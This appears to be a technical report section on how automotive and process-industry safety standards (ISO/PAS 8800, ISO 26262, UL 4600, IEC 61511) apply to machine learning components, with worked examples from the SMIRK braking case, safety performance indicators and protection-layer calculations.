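People who did not develop the model prepare a separate data set for verification, with extra images at the extremes, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. PAS 8800 requires each test case to have pass and fail criteria, and developers must choose test methods from a list in ISO 26262, such as testing at boundary values. The network in the example kept its mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. Beyond that level, another part of the car must detect the fog and respond. The developers must also confirm that the complete vehicle system fulfils the original safety requirements.

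The evidence goes into an assurance argument, which is a safety case for the AI system. PAS 8800 gives an example structure for this argument in an annex. The standard's clause on operation covers collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the argument, and retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying a model. The argument therefore remains subject to revision for as long as the cars are on the road, and the manufacturer may have to revise it if the model starts missing more road signs.

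### Whether a network inherits an ASIL

In ISO 26262, an ASIL is assigned to a safety requirement, and any element that has to fulfil the requirement inherits it. A network that must fulfil an ASIL B requirement therefore inherits ASIL B. But the level affects the parts of the AI system differently.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) places the trained model and the AI system as a whole under PAS 8800, and the rest of the vehicle function under ISO 26262. Conventional software inside the AI system, such as a program that resizes images, also stays under ISO 26262. ASIL B has its usual meaning for the parts under ISO 26262, so developers use the methods graded for ASIL B and the hardware has to meet the matching failure targets. Hawkins reproduces the provision that makes ISO 26262 binding for random hardware faults and classic systematic faults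 in the AI system.

PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for the trained model. An annex identifies the gaps, much as Salay and Czarnecki's count did, and in ISO's draft of August 2024 it covers the parts of ISO 26262 on system and software development. But none of the model requirements that Hawkins reproduces converts an ASIL into a permitted error rate. The requirement on test methods refers to a list that ISO 26262 grades by ASIL, and the others are the same for ASIL A as for ASIL D. An inherited ASIL therefore places substantial requirements on the computer that runs the network but does little to limit how often the network may miss a pedestrian.

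### No target figures

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general targets. According to its introduction, AI has many uses and changes quickly, so the committee considered it impossible to specify in detail which process or product characteristics would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The document discusses the role of quantitative targets in an assurance argument, but each project has to derive its own.

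PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates or similar targets and assigned those targets to the AI component. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems, which drive the car but may ask a person to take over. A developer might therefore meet every PAS 8800 requirement for the AI system and still lack a sound reason for choosing a target of 95 per cent instead of 99.

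### What conformity amounts to

Many of the requirements in PAS 8800 oblige developers to justify claims, such as that the chosen AI technology can meet its safety requirements or that their design and development measures are effective. An assessor can check that these justifications exist, that the planned documents are complete and that the tests match the requirements, but must use judgement to decide whether the arguments are convincing.

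A network can also conform to PAS 8800 without fully meeting its safety requirements. Hawkins lists a requirement to report any shortfall to the vehicle's developers, including when the AI system meets its safety requirements for only some inputs. The developers can then restrict the car to certain roads, add a sensor or relax the requirement if the analysis allows it. This is good engineering practice, but a claim of conformity should therefore come with the list of known insufficiencies. The claim alone does not establish an ASIL or a failure rate.

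### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 allows developers to split a requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to a lower ASIL. The original level follows in brackets, as in ASIL B(D).

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

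Each element must be able to fulfil the original safety requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. The split lowers the rigour required in development, but it does not relax the targets for random hardware failure or permit an element to perform worse.

The most useful split for a learned component is the one with QM. If conventional equipment fulfils an ASIL D requirement alone, the network beside it can be QM and is then not credited. A split into B(D) and B(D), for example between a camera network and a lidar network, would credit both networks. The developer would have to show that each could fulfil the requirement alone and that they rarely fail together. Cao and colleagues found that camera and lidar systems can miss the same objects, which suggests that this would be difficult.

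Skoglund and colleagues give an example in which conventional equipment can provide most of the protection. A network estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the charger stops at an estimate of 90 per cent and the network reads 20 percentage points too low, the charger will try to fill the battery to 110 per cent. Overcharging can lead to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. A simple monitor checks for the danger directly, like the pressure monitor on the tank. It measures voltage and temperature and blocks the network's output before thermal runaway occurs.

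Skoglund and colleagues conclude that if the monitor cannot intervene in every failure mode of the network, the network keeps some of the safety requirements, as it did in their case. They went through the typical sensor failures listed in ISO 26262 and assigned each safeguard to the monitor or the network. The network still had to handle values that are stuck, offset, oscillating or out of range. Developers need evidence under PAS 8800 for the requirements that stay with the network, and the researchers began to collect it by feeding disturbed sensor signals into the network.

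A conventional rule, such as a limit on how long the system may brake, reduces only the danger of unnecessary braking. As with the factory camera, no comparable monitor exists for a person the system fails to detect.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Carmakers rarely publish safety cases, so the most detailed public example comes from a research project. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. The researchers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. They published its software, data and complete safety case, which follows ISO 21448 and AMLAS and predates PAS 8800.

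SMIRK assists a human driver. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network detects one, an anomaly detector, which is also a learned component, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Simple rules then check whether the detection is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks, so they protect against unnecessary braking but not against missed pedestrians.

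The team kept the operating conditions very simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The simulator produced 4,928 scenarios with people and 100 with shapes such as cones and pyramids, about 185 gigabytes of data. The scenarios with people use eight human figures: three for training, two for the developers' own tests and three for verification. Engineers outside the model's development team carried out the verification on 208,884 images.

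The verification produced these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | at most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

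Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the anomaly detector meets every requirement. The last row contradicts this. The specification demands that in 99 per cent of five-frame sequences the system misses no pedestrian more than once, so at most 1 per cent of sequences may fail. The evaluation used a limit of 3 per cent. By the original wording, the network alone fails on false detections, and the network with the anomaly detector fails on repeated misses. (About half of the network's false detections were badly fitting boxes around real children, for whom braking would be right, so its failure is less serious than it looks.)

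The anomaly detector's effect on misses is more worrying than the mismatch in limits. It removed nearly all the false detections, but within 50 metres the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927. Almost all the increase came from one figure, the male construction worker, who was the only man in the verification set. The network alone missed him in 54 images, and the complete system missed him in 2,600. Nobody in the training data wore work clothes, so the detector presumably rejected him as unfamiliar input, as it was designed to do.

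SMIRK also continues to reject an object once the anomaly detector has rejected it, whatever later frames show, so one rejected image can mean a missed person. For a safety claim, the number that matters is therefore how many of the worker's 616 scenarios the 2,600 images come from. The published totals do not show whether that is a small share or most of them.

Tests of the complete system gave better results. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, four of them with the construction worker, SMIRK started to brake at the first possible moment every time. The car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one case, a person only 20 metres away ran towards the car, which barely slowed from 16 metres per second. In the other, braking reduced the speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. SMIRK never braked for the geometric shapes, and it also passed slightly varied versions of all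 the scenarios.

The system braked correctly for a pedestrian 50 times out of 50, counting the varied versions. Even if these had been a random sample of real encounters, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate would be 5.8 per cent. The verification images do not add much evidence, because 208,884 images of three figures are closer to a sample of three independent people than to one of 208,884. Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it worked for SMIRK, rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of accidents. Their hazard analysis rates both hazards in words but does not assign an ASIL to either.

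SMIRK is therefore good evidence that a small team can produce all 34 documents AMLAS calls for and connect them in an argument, but much weaker evidence that such an argument supports an integrity level. The project also had a problem unrelated to machine learning, because its industrial partners were so concerned about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. A manufacturer could hardly do that in a real safety case, where assessors need to know who is responsible for each judgement.

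### What a certificate covers

An automotive certificate may cover a company's development process, a chip, a software tool or a trained model, and announcements do not always make clear which. Certification of a process shows that the company has suitable procedures, and certification of a tool gives some confidence that the tool converts or tests a model correctly. To learn how often a network misses pedestrians, an assessor has to examine the trained model together with its data and operating conditions.

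For example, *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the chip designer Andes Technology announced an ASIL D certificate for its D45-SE processor. The testing company SGS-TÜV Saar assessed the processor under ISO 26262, not ISO/PAS 8800. The processor has two cores that perform the same calculation and compare the results, and memory that corrects errors. These features catch hardware errors, as repeating a calculation and voting on the results does, but they don't catch a model's failure to detect a pedestrian.

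### The next edition

Under ISO's rules, a publicly available specification such as PAS 8800 is valid for three years, with one possible extension of up to three more. ISO must convert PAS 8800 into another kind of document or withdraw it by December 2030 at the latest.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. Its catalogue now lists two proposed replacement parts as abandoned. Both would have been publicly available specifications, like the current document, rather than International Standards. The part with the general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, is listed as abandoned on 16 March 2026. The 2024 edition remains in force, but a manufacturer that starts a new model now may have to update its assurance argument to a later edition while the cars are still in production.

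## UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case for the complete vehicle, whereas the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system in a car. The safety case must also cover everything else the vehicle's safety depends on, such as maintenance or a route planner in a data centre. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body, published the first edition in April 2020. The third and current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added driverless trucks.

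Work on UL 4600 began shortly after a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the lead technical contributor was Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Edge Case Research. A panel of 31 experts, including people from Uber, Nissan, Intel, an insurer, a consumer group and the US Department of Transportation, voted to approve the text.

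UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its scope excludes any safety credit for a human driver or supervisor (UL, 2023). SMIRK assists a human driver, so most of its safety argument would fall outside the standard. The counterpart to the factory camera here is a driverless car's pedestrian detection network, because nobody can step on the brake if the network misses someone.

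### Prompts and assessors

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements", the topics the safety case should address. The prompts range from "recommended" to "mandatory", and some describe pitfalls. Koopman calls them a list of "Did you think of that?" items, one of which is whether the car can detect black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

Developers may skip topics that don't apply to their vehicle and exclude difficult conditions from its permitted use, but they have to argue that the exclusion is safe. UL gives the example of a car not supposed to drive in snow. Snow may still fall unexpectedly during a trip, so the safety case has to show that the car can stop in its lane and that such stops will be rare enough for the risk to be acceptable. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a team that covers every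 prompt may still overlook something.

The development team first assesses its own safety case, and an independent assessor then examines it. Under the first edition, the assessor mainly checked whether the case was complete and traceable. The second edition, issued in 2022, extended the assessor's role to the technical substance of the case, according to Koopman's web page for *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022). The assessor may work for the same company as the developers, but independently of them. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that, under the first edition, the assessment report stated how far the case conformed to the standard but not what the case contained, and the company did not have to publish any of it.

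### Demands on a learned component

UL 4600 covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training, test and field data. The developer of the pedestrian network therefore has to argue that flaws in the training images do not make the risk unacceptable. Borg and colleagues made a similar argument for SMIRK, with a separate claim for each of the four data properties in AMLAS, each supported by a section of a validation report. This did not prevent SMIRK's problem with the construction worker, and an assessor who checked only that each claim had evidence would probably not have noticed it.

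*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes how the voting draft of UL 4600's first edition treats the validation of perception. To support the claim that perception performs acceptably, developers must provide at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. They may add other measures, and the draft does not prescribe how to test. The safety case also covers robustness, because the scope includes operation with inaccurate or misleading sensor data, for example from a lens covered in mud.

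A retrained model counts as a change to the vehicle. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) go through the relevant UL 4600 clauses in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. Developers must mitigate the risks of software updates and consider, in their impact analysis, whether their in-service measurements also need updating. They must also link these measurements to the configuration that produced them, which helps prevent the old network's good record from hiding poor performance by the retrained one.

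### From a claim to an indicator

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, point out that a camera's rate of missed detections is not an SPI by itself, because whether a 1 per cent rate is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives. Once the developer sets a threshold, a measurement beyond it means the claim is false and the safety case needs correcting, even if nobody has been hurt.

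Slides by Koopman (2021) divide a safety argument about pedestrians into three claims: the car detects them, drives around those it detects, and stops if it can't. For example, a car that travels at up to 50 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs up to about 23 metres to stop. To support the first claim, its developer might therefore require it to detect every visible pedestrian at least 30 metres ahead and count anything later as a late detection.

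Suppose the camera and the lidar each detect 1 per cent of pedestrians late. If these errors were independent, both sensors would be late for one pedestrian in 10,000. The developer allows for some shared errors and claims that the car as a whole is late for at most two in 10,000. The argument could then look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Claim | Evidence before release | Indicator in service | Threshold |
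|---|---|---|---|
| The camera network detects pedestrians in time | Labelled recordings from the streets where the car will drive | Pedestrians the lidar detects in time but the camera does not | 1 in 100 |
| The two sensors are rarely late for the same person | Recordings from both sensors together | Pedestrians whom neither sensor detects until they are within 30 metres | 2 in 10,000 |
| The car keeps its distance from pedestrians | Simulation and track tests | Entries into a buffer zone around a pedestrian | 1 in 10,000 km |
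| The car rarely hits pedestrians | All of the above | Collisions with pedestrians | 1 in 100 million km |

Under the zero-failure formula, supporting the second claim at 95 per cent confidence requires about 15,000 independent pedestrians with no late detections. A test of that size is feasible, but the pedestrians must also be a representative sample of those in the city, which is harder to achieve.

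Suppose that after release the fleet passes a million pedestrians a month. The threshold allows 200 late detections, and one month there are 260. If the detections are independent, chance would typically move the count by only about 14 either way, so the claim is almost certainly false. The engineers review the recordings and find that many of the extra late detections involve a rain cape that a delivery company has just issued to its couriers.

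Ratiu and colleagues list possible responses, from lower speeds and restricted areas to grounding the fleet. The developers could limit the cars to 40 km/h in rain, which would shorten the stopping distance to about 16 metres, while they collect images of the capes and retrain the network. They would also have to revise the safety case, since its evidence evidently did not cover such clothing.

The indicator works only because one of the sensors eventually detects the person. Software can then go back through the recording to find when the person should have been detected. If neither sensor ever detects the person, the log has no entry. Ratiu and colleagues point out more generally that a violated SPI falsifies its claim, but a satisfied one does not prove it. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. For example, if a car hits somebody while every detection indicator is within its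 threshold, the set of indicators was inadequate.

Collisions are a lagging indicator, because they reveal a problem only after the harm. Late detections are a leading indicator, and UL 4600 does not allow a set of only lagging indicators. Rare events are also hard to interpret. Koopman and Kane note that a single incident may be the one that the budget allows. If the fleet in the example has driven 10 million km and meets its collision limit, it still has up to a 10 per cent chance of at least one collision. Two collisions would be much stronger evidence that the fleet does not meet the limit, because the chance of two or more would be at most about 0.5 per cent if it did.

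### How SILs and ASILs enter the case

UL 4600 assigns no SILs or ASILs. Developers can use evidence from other standards to support individual claims, and the scope specifically includes how conformity with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 contributes to the safety case. Different subsystems may also follow different functional safety standards. A brake controller developed to ASIL D would support the claim that the car stops when its computer commands it to. IEC 61508 evidence could support a claim about equipment outside the car. Neither would support the claim that the neural network detects pedestrians. The developer could support that claim with an argument under ISO/PAS 8800.

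ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event separately, so a vehicle might have a hundred hazards that each look acceptable but together pose too much risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 instead addresses overall risk and highly recommends summing it.

A developer could try to translate the pedestrian claim into a SIL. If the car passes 100 pedestrians an hour and one in 10,000 steps into its path, there are 0.01 demands an hour. With two late detections in 10,000, the rate of dangerous failures is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band, though the figure alone would not establish SIL 1. The calculation also assumes that people who step into the road are as easy to detect as everyone else, but many of them come out from behind parked cars.

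### What to argue and how

Braband and Schäbe criticised the 2019 draft of UL 4600 for specifying what developers should argue but not how. They quote its preface: "Conformance with this standard is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle." Under the standard, one assessor of the pedestrian network could defend accepting footage of 15,000 people in one city in summer, and another could defend requiring footage from several cities and in winter.

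*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, so the developer, who writes the safety case, also decides what it has to show. The standard's scope excludes how much risk society should accept as a matter of law, policy and ethics.

Koopman argues, against those who thought it too early for a standard, that UL 4600 requires no specific technology or design and so will not lock in outdated methods. When the first edition appeared, the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it. He told Mobility Engineering Technology that developers could choose their sensors and software, but not how they described the vehicle's safety. Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the panel, likewise said that nobody could design a vehicle from UL 4600. He thought its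 value lay in making companies structure their argument.

The history of ISO 26262 supports Koopman's argument. The 2011 edition had a fixed list of techniques, and Salay and colleagues found that many of them did not apply to machine learning. A list of techniques for neural networks written in 2020 might well have become just as outdated.

However, his answer is less convincing on risk targets. The SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour doesn't prescribe a sensor or a training method, and it has outlasted several generations of technology. A standard could leave the techniques open and still limit how often a car may hit someone. UL 4600 leaves that limit out because setting it is a political decision, which is a reasonable position for a standards committee. But two conforming cars may therefore have very different levels of risk.

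### Claims of conformity

UL 4600 has no special certificate. UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes it, says companies may use it as guidance rather than as a certification programme. Koopman remarked in 2020 that only the people present know that an assessor has signed off a safety case. It is therefore hard to tell from public statements how many vehicles conform.

Waymo and Aurora refer to UL 4600 in their published descriptions of their safety cases. Gatik, which runs delivery trucks, calls it the foundation of its safety case framework. The testing company TÜV SÜD has independently reviewed two phases of Gatik's own assessment framework, safety case evaluation and functional safety, according to Automated Warehouse's *Gatik autonomous trucks get safety validation from TUV SUD*. FreightWaves' *Independent safety review advances Gatik toward driverless truck deployment* contrasts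 this with other companies' self-certification. The review is better evidence than a company's own statement, but it isn't a finding that the trucks conform to UL 4600.

The truck maker Einride says it follows UL 4600, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 in developing its technology. EVMagz reports that an outside review of how the company manages safety-related changes was still in progress. That review covers procedures, so it would not establish how well any particular version of the software detects pedestrians. Torc, another truck developer, requires a third party to endorse its safety case before it drives trucks without a person on board.

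### Bills that would require a safety case

UL 4600 is voluntary, but two bills before the US Congress in 2026 would make safety cases compulsory. One, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would require manufacturers of automated vehicles to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. As of a January hearing, the draft let manufacturers certify their own safety cases and restricted state regulation of vehicles with a case on file, Smart Cities Dive reported. Under such a law, a weak safety case could have more serious consequences than under a voluntary standard, because it might also keep a state from intervening.

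The second is the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill that, according to NACo (2026), the leaders of a House committee introduced in May. UL Standards & Engagement says the bill would require manufacturers to provide a safety case showing that a truck with an automated driving system is at least as safe as one without. It recommends UL 4600 as a way to meet the bill's provisions on automated trucks, and reports that UL 4600 is on its way to becoming a Chinese national standard.

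A comparison with conventional trucks would supply the risk target that UL 4600 leaves the developer to set. Meeting that target would be hard to demonstrate before launch, because showing a low rate of fatal crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The first safety cases would therefore have to rely on tests of individual claims, such as the one about late detections, and on an assessor's judgement that the tests together are enough.

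## Protection layers and advisory models in the process industries

Chemical plants and oil and gas installations put several safeguards between a fault and an accident, so each safeguard can be much less reliable than a driverless car's pedestrian detection. Some need to work only nine times out of ten. A learned model might well be that reliable, but it also has to fail independently of the other safeguards, and many models in a plant rely on the same instruments as those safeguards.

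The sector standard is IEC 61511, whose current edition dates from 2016. Under it, plant owners and system integrators may count a safeguard only if it is an independent protection layer, meaning that neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer can disable it.

### The layers around a process

In Lundteigen's tank example, the first layer is the control system, which holds the pressure at its normal value while operators watch. If the pressure rises too far, an alarm sounds and an operator can step in. The next layer is the safety instrumented function (the standard's term for a safety function that instruments carry out), which closes the inlet valve. The relief valve is the layer after that. If the tank bursts anyway, gas detectors, water sprays and fire brigades can limit the damage.

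An installation often has several instrumented systems. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes those on an offshore platform. The process shutdown system protects individual units, the emergency shutdown system acts across the whole platform and can cut the main power, and the fire and gas system detects leaks and flames. Each should have its own sensors, logic and valves. In practice, the process and emergency shutdown systems sometimes share a valve, but each still needs its own solenoid to close it. With several layers, SIL 1 or SIL 2 is often enough for a single function, and SIL 3 is rarer.

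### Counting the layers

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the US Center for Chemical Process Safety, multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by each layer's probability of failure, as in the tank example. Part 3 of the IEC standard includes LOPA as an informative annex, so a plant may use another method.

Suppose the tank's pressure control loop fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. The relief valve fails on one demand in 100, and the owner tolerates a burst tank 10⁻⁵ times a year. The instrumented function must then satisfy

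0.1 × 10⁻² × PFD = 10⁻⁵

which gives a PFD of 10⁻², so the function again needs SIL 2. Now add a learned model that recognises the start of a pressure build-up from temperatures and flows and reduces the inflow. If the analysts credit it at 0.1, the equation becomes

0.1 × 0.1 × 10⁻² × PFD = 10⁻⁵

and the function needs a PFD of only 10⁻¹, at the edge of SIL 1.

The owner has a strong incentive to claim that credit. With the illustrative failure rates used earlier for the transmitter, controller and valve, a PFD of 10⁻² requires a proof test about every seven months, while a PFD of 10⁻¹ requires one only every five and a half years.

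A model that recognises only some causes relaxes the required PFD by less. A LOPA table has a row for each initiating event, and the analysts add up the resulting accident frequencies. In an example by Lundteigen, the total is one accident in 833 years, against a criterion of one in 10,000. A further function with a PFD of 0.05 brings the total to one in about 16,700 years. For the model at the tank, suppose that half of the 0.1 events a year are slow build-ups, which it recognises, and half are sudden valve closures, which it doesn't. The analysts may then enter 0.1 for the model in the row for build-ups but must enter 1 in the row for valve closures. The required PFD rises from 0.01 to only 0.018, whereas it would rise to 0.1 if the model recognised both causes.

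### What a layer without a SIL may claim

Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a member of ISA 84, the American committee for the standard, goes through the relevant clauses in a podcast recorded in January 2025. Clause 9.3.2 limits the risk reduction claimed for a control-system layer to a factor of 10. Lundteigen explains that nobody can argue that a control system is more reliable than the minimum expected of a SIL 1 function.

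Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which a liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and may burst. A safety function can shut off the fuel, but restarting the heater takes a long time and the plant loses a lot of production. Some plants therefore delay the trip and let the control system turn the flame down to a minimum first. A plant can credit this turndown with the full factor of 10 if it designs, documents and tests the function properly.

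A learned model could replace the simple low-flow rule. Because the control system doesn't have to meet the standard's requirements for safety systems, designers could, on the face of it, claim a risk reduction factor of 10 for the model without satisfying the software rules that make a SIL so difficult to achieve. If they claimed a factor of 11, all of those rules would apply. This is probably the easiest credit for a learned component to get in any of the industries discussed here, but several other conditions apply.

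The first is a limit on how much of one accident scenario may depend on the control system. If a control-system failure starts the event, the analysts may credit one control-system layer; otherwise, they may credit two. Suppose the heater also has a high-temperature alarm that reaches the operator through the control system. If a failed control loop stops the flow, the plant may count either the alarm or the flame reduction. If a failed pump stops it, the plant may count both, but a learned model in the same control system would be a third layer and get no credit. A plant that already uses its full allowance can credit a model only by giving up credit for a simpler layer.

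Marszal supports the limit of two layers with fault tree analysis, which calculates how combinations of component failures lead to an accident. Two layers that share only the central processor can reach a combined risk reduction factor of 100, but three cannot reach 1,000. Each layer needs its own sensors, input and output cards, and final devices. A standby controller doesn't count as independent, because the two controllers share components and the standby never takes over if the first controller's fault goes undetected.

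### When the model shares a transmitter

The tank's initiating event was a failure of the pressure control loop. If a faulty transmitter caused the failure and the model takes its input from the same transmitter, the model receives the same false reading, so its credit for that event must be 1, meaning no risk reduction.

The model might instead share a transmitter with the instrumented function. If the plant has stretched the test interval to five and a half years, the transmitter contributes about 0.024 to each layer's failure probability of 0.1. Treating the remaining 0.076 as independent, both layers fail together with a probability of

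0.024 + 0.076 × 0.076 ≈ 0.030

The analysis assumed a joint probability of 0.01, so the tank would burst three times as often as the owner tolerates. If the two layers also close the same inlet valve, the joint probability is at least 0.098. The model then provides almost no protection, although the analysis still assumes that it reduces the risk by a factor of 10.

A designer can leave the shared transmitter out of the model's inputs, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate. Other dependencies are harder to deal with. Notes to the standard list networks, program databases, engineering tools, operator screens and bypass tools as dependencies that analysts can consider. A model on an office server that reads the plant's data archive may depend on most of them.

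### Evidence for a factor of ten

The required performance is achievable but hard to demonstrate with real demands. By the zero-failure formula, 29 independent demands without a miss support a PFD of 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence. If a dangerous build-up occurs in the tank once every ten years, collecting 29 real ones would take 290 years. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026), a feasibility study on ethylene oxide production, describes the scarcity of real failure data as a major challenge in chemical process safety. Its method learns logical rules for classifying failures. A reviewer can check these rules more easily than the parameters of a network, but the method still needs representative failures to learn from.

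Simulated upsets could fill the gap, and the simulator could be much less accurate for a claim of one failure in ten than for the factory camera. The plant would still have to test the complete layer, including the valve, at suitable intervals, protect it against tampering and manage every change to it, including retraining. In January 2025, ISA 84 was working on a further standard, ISA-84.91.03. It would require plants to document and test all instrumented layers they take credit for, including those without a SIL, so a model that nobody has tested since installation would not qualify.

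### Five uses of a learned model

| Use | Credit it could earn | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning to an operator | Up to 10, for model and operator together | The operator's response must not already have credit |
| Soft sensor that triggers a control action | Up to 10 | Its inputs must be separate from those of other layers |
| Fault diagnosis of valves and transmitters | None as a layer, but possibly a lower failure rate | The plant must treat it as part of the safety function |
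| Optimising control | None | Analysts must count the upsets it causes |
| Trip decision | The SIL of the function | The whole of the evidence for a SIL |

An early warning reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) examined such uses in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence in the petroleum sector*, a report by the assurance company DNV for Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. They note that the standards recommend a maximum factor of 10 for any barrier that a person has to activate. If the model warns in 95 per cent of upsets and the operator responds correctly to 90 per cent of warnings, the combined probability of failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.145, which exceeds the 0.1 allowed for a factor of 10. False warnings make this worse, because at one a week operators would see about 520 for each real upset at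 the tank. Most early-warning models should therefore stay advisory.

A **soft sensor** calculates a quantity that no instrument measures directly, such as the amount of unreacted chemical in a reactor. Suppose one has its own five transmitters, needs all of them, and cuts the feed through its own valve. With the earlier failure rates and yearly tests, the transmitters contribute 0.022 to the failure probability and the valve 0.013. That leaves 0.065 for the model and the rest of the equipment, which is a realistic target. The model can deteriorate as the equipment changes, for instance when a catalyst ages, but laboratory samples regularly show whether its estimate is right, at least in normal operation. Of the uses that need no SIL, this one has the best case for credit.

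Fault diagnosis affects the failure rate of the safety function. A model might detect from small movements that a shutdown valve is beginning to stick. If the operator assumes that the model finds 60 per cent of the valve's dangerous faults, the total rate of hidden faults falls from 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the test interval for a PFD of 10⁻² can increase from about seven months to twelve. If the model finds none of these faults, the PFD at the twelve-month interval is 0.018. Extending the interval on this basis makes the diagnosis part of the safety claim (level A2 in TR 5469's scheme), so the operator needs evidence for the 60 per cent. It is safer to use the model to trigger additional maintenance and leave the test interval unchanged.

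In a 2024 presentation, *AI and Functional safety – Pain or gain or both?*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig suggest that AI could help staff analyse and classify recorded failures. Plants use those classifications to recalculate failure rates, and a lower rate can justify longer test intervals. If the software wrongly labels half of the dangerous hidden failures as safe, the calculated rate of dangerous hidden failures halves. A plant that then doubles its test interval also doubles the real PFD, although the software never operated the valve. A person should check a sample of the classifications, especially those marked safe.

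Optimising control often makes money by running the process closer to its limits. Markussen and colleagues accept that AI in the control system may not affect safety if an automatic function measures the limits directly and shuts down in time. They also advise training the model not to challenge the trip limits, to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. There is also a safety reason for this, because extra demands on the shutdown function mean more accidents. If the optimiser raises the rate of dangerous pressure build-ups from 0.1 to 0.4 a year, the tank bursts four times as often. To compensate, the shutdown function would need a PFD of 0.0025 and a proof test about every seven weeks.

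Analysts can claim only limited credit for an optimiser that prevents upsets. According to Kenexis, clause 8.2.2 doesn't let them assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system as an initiating event. That is 0.088 a year, only slightly below the 0.1 already in the calculation. To claim a lower rate, they have to treat the controller as a SIL 1 system. But they must count any additional upsets in full, and the old controller's records don't show how many the new one will cause. A plant can find out fairly easily by counting how often the pressure crosses the alarm limit before and after the change.

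The trip decision requires the most evidence. Markussen and colleagues did not expect AI in petroleum safety functions in the near future, because these functions use simple logic and the extra complexity is hard to justify. A pressure limit already detects the danger at the tank. Myklebust and colleagues foresee AI inside a safety instrumented function only "in rare cases". It would require additional work, such as data preparation, training and monitoring for drift, which existing functional safety standards do not cover. INERIS was similarly sceptical about IEC 61508.

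Letting a machine learning model trip the plant is more plausible where only a person can start the shutdown today. For example, a model could recognise a gas leak on camera and activate the emergency shutdown if nobody has pressed the button. The plant could keep its existing credit for the operator and claim none for the model. It would still have to examine false trips, because a sudden loss of power or an interrupted chemical reaction can be dangerous in itself.

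### How much authority the guidance has

The limits in clause 9.3 are requirements of an International Standard. The documents that discuss AI in process plants have much less authority, and none of them can raise the limit of 10.

Havtil has told companies that its technology-neutral regulations apply equally to AI (*Follow up of artificial intelligence and safety*). A company may therefore use a learned model if it can show that it maintains the required level of safety. *Risk Management and Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence in a High Hazard Industry*, by Havtil specialists Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), describes limited knowledge of AI's consequences and greater uncertainty than with other technologies.

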